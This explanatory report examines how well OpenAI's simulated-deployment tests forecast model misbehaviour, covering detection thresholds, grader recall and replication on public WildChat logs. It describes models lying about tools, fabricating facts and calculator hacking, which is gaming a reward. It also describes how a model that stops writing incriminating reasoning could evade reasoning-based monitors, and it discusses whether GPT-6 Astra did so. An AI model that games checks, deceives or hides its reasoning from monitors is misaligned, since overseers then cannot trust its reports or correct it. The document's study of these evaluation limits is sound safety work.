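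Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. A model comparing real sessions with simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the model imitating the tools had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

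### How rare a new behaviour the audit could find

The researchers also searched real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They calculated how common a new behaviour would have to be for this result to rule it out.

They assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new behaviours to find. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. Dividing that 5% among ten behaviours leaves 0.5% for each, so the threshold θ is the lowest rate at which

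P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N replies) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

For rare events, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, N × θ. If the expected number is ten, chance will produce fewer than ten about 46% of the time. The probability drops to 0.5% only when the expected number reaches about 20. With N at about 700,000,

θ ≈ 20/700,000 ≈ 0.0029%

or one reply in 35,000. A new behaviour just below this rate could occur almost 290 times a day on the chatbot with 10 million daily responses, or about 104,000 times a year, without contradicting the result. That figure is a limit on what the audit could have missed and does not estimate how much it did miss.

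The calculation also assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that has appeared ten times. If the audit recognised each occurrence only half the time and needed ten recognised cases, the expected number of occurrences would have to be 40 instead of 20, and the threshold would double to about 0.0057%. If it never recognised the behaviour, no sample would be large enough. The only evidence for the audit's recall is that the researchers found in retrospect that it would have caught calculator hacking in simulated replies from GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour.

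An audit before release may also miss a behaviour because the simulation does not reproduce it. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 200,000 replies at the forecast rate would have contained three or four cases, compared with about 70 in the same number of real replies.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a run of one million would probably miss. The run would have about a 10% chance of containing even one such failure, and one example is too few to estimate a rate. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, but they say this would still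 fail if a new model's abilities created risks that old conversations did not bring out. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

### What a shared grader can hide

Because the same grader scores the simulated and the real replies, a close match validates the forecast of the measured rate but not the true rate itself. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 replies, both in the simulation and in use, and the grader never raises a false alarm.

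| Grader's recall | Forecast per 100,000 | Measured in use | Missed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 4 | 4 | 36 |

The forecast looks perfect in every row, even where the grader misses nine out of ten cases.

A correct prediction of direction has the same weakness. Suppose the old model misbehaves 40 times in 100,000 replies and the grader catches 80% of them, so the measured rate is 32 per 100,000. The new model misbehaves 60 times in 100,000 replies, but in a style the grader recognises only 40% of the time, so its measured rate is 24. The simulation would predict a fall from 32 to 24, and measurements after release would match, even though actual misbehaviour had risen by half.

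As with Anthropic's weapons classifiers, a low flag rate limits false alarms but not misses. A grader that flags 0.8 of every 100,000 replies for extremism could still miss most of the extremist ones.

A match between the predicted and observed rates is still useful evidence that the old conversations and the simulated product resemble real use well enough to predict the rate the grader will report. The comparison can reveal an unrealistic simulation, as the failure on calculator hacking shows, but not harm that the grader misses in the same proportion in simulated and real conversations.

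Some categories depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. For example, the grader counts a "fabricated fact" only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would therefore appear more honest in both the predicted and observed rates. The blogger thezvi objects to this way of judging misalignment in *GPT-5.6*, because it excludes misalignment that occurs without incriminating reasoning.

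The concern is greater for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the detector relied on that reasoning and its recall had dropped from 80% to 40%, the flags would have halved with no change in behaviour. There is no direct evidence that this happened. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, and most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try.

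In the main study, the predicted and observed rates also both exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone seeking help with a crime might well prefer a temporary chat. If misbehaviour is more common in the excluded conversations, both rates will be too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

To find the grader's misses, people would have to label some of the replies it did not flag, without knowing its verdict. A random sample of those replies would again contain very few misses. If the grader caught half of GPT-5.4's extremist replies and raised no false alarms, it would have missed about 32 in 700,000.

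A second model with a low threshold could narrow the search. If it picked out 7,000 of the unflagged replies, including 25 of the 32 misses, reviewers who read all 7,000 would learn that the grader's recall is at most 32 out of 57, or 56%. They would still need a weighted sample of the remaining replies, because the second model may also miss some kinds of misbehaviour.

Labelling simulated and real replies from each model in this way would show whether the grader's recall had changed between models. It would also let OpenAI correct the forecasts for the grader's errors, as it could with a detector of distress in ChatGPT conversations. The GPT-5.6 card says the labels may have limited precision, especially for rare behaviours.

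### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of its conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

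*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The rates estimated from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in deployment. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the measured rate, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones but often too rough to compare two models. In the WildChat test, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in deployment, although the original WildChat conversations contained no examples of it.

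Forecast errors for the six categories most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. This is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A sample of 100,000 is also too small, by the rule of three, to reliably detect behaviours rarer than about 0.003%, and GPT-5.2's measured rate of extremism was less than a third of that.

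Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on misalignment rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled.

The researchers also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 as the judge without a fixed list of misbehaviours. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models. Using the older OpenAI model o3 as the judge reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs of models. But o3 could share the same bias, so a judge from another company, checked against human labels, would be a stronger test.

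WildChat's conversations are public, so independent researchers can look for misses in ways that private data doesn't allow. They can generate the replies themselves, use different graders and have people read the replies those graders passed as safe. They still depend on OpenAI for the rates of the same misbehaviour in ChatGPT, which OpenAI measures with its own grader.
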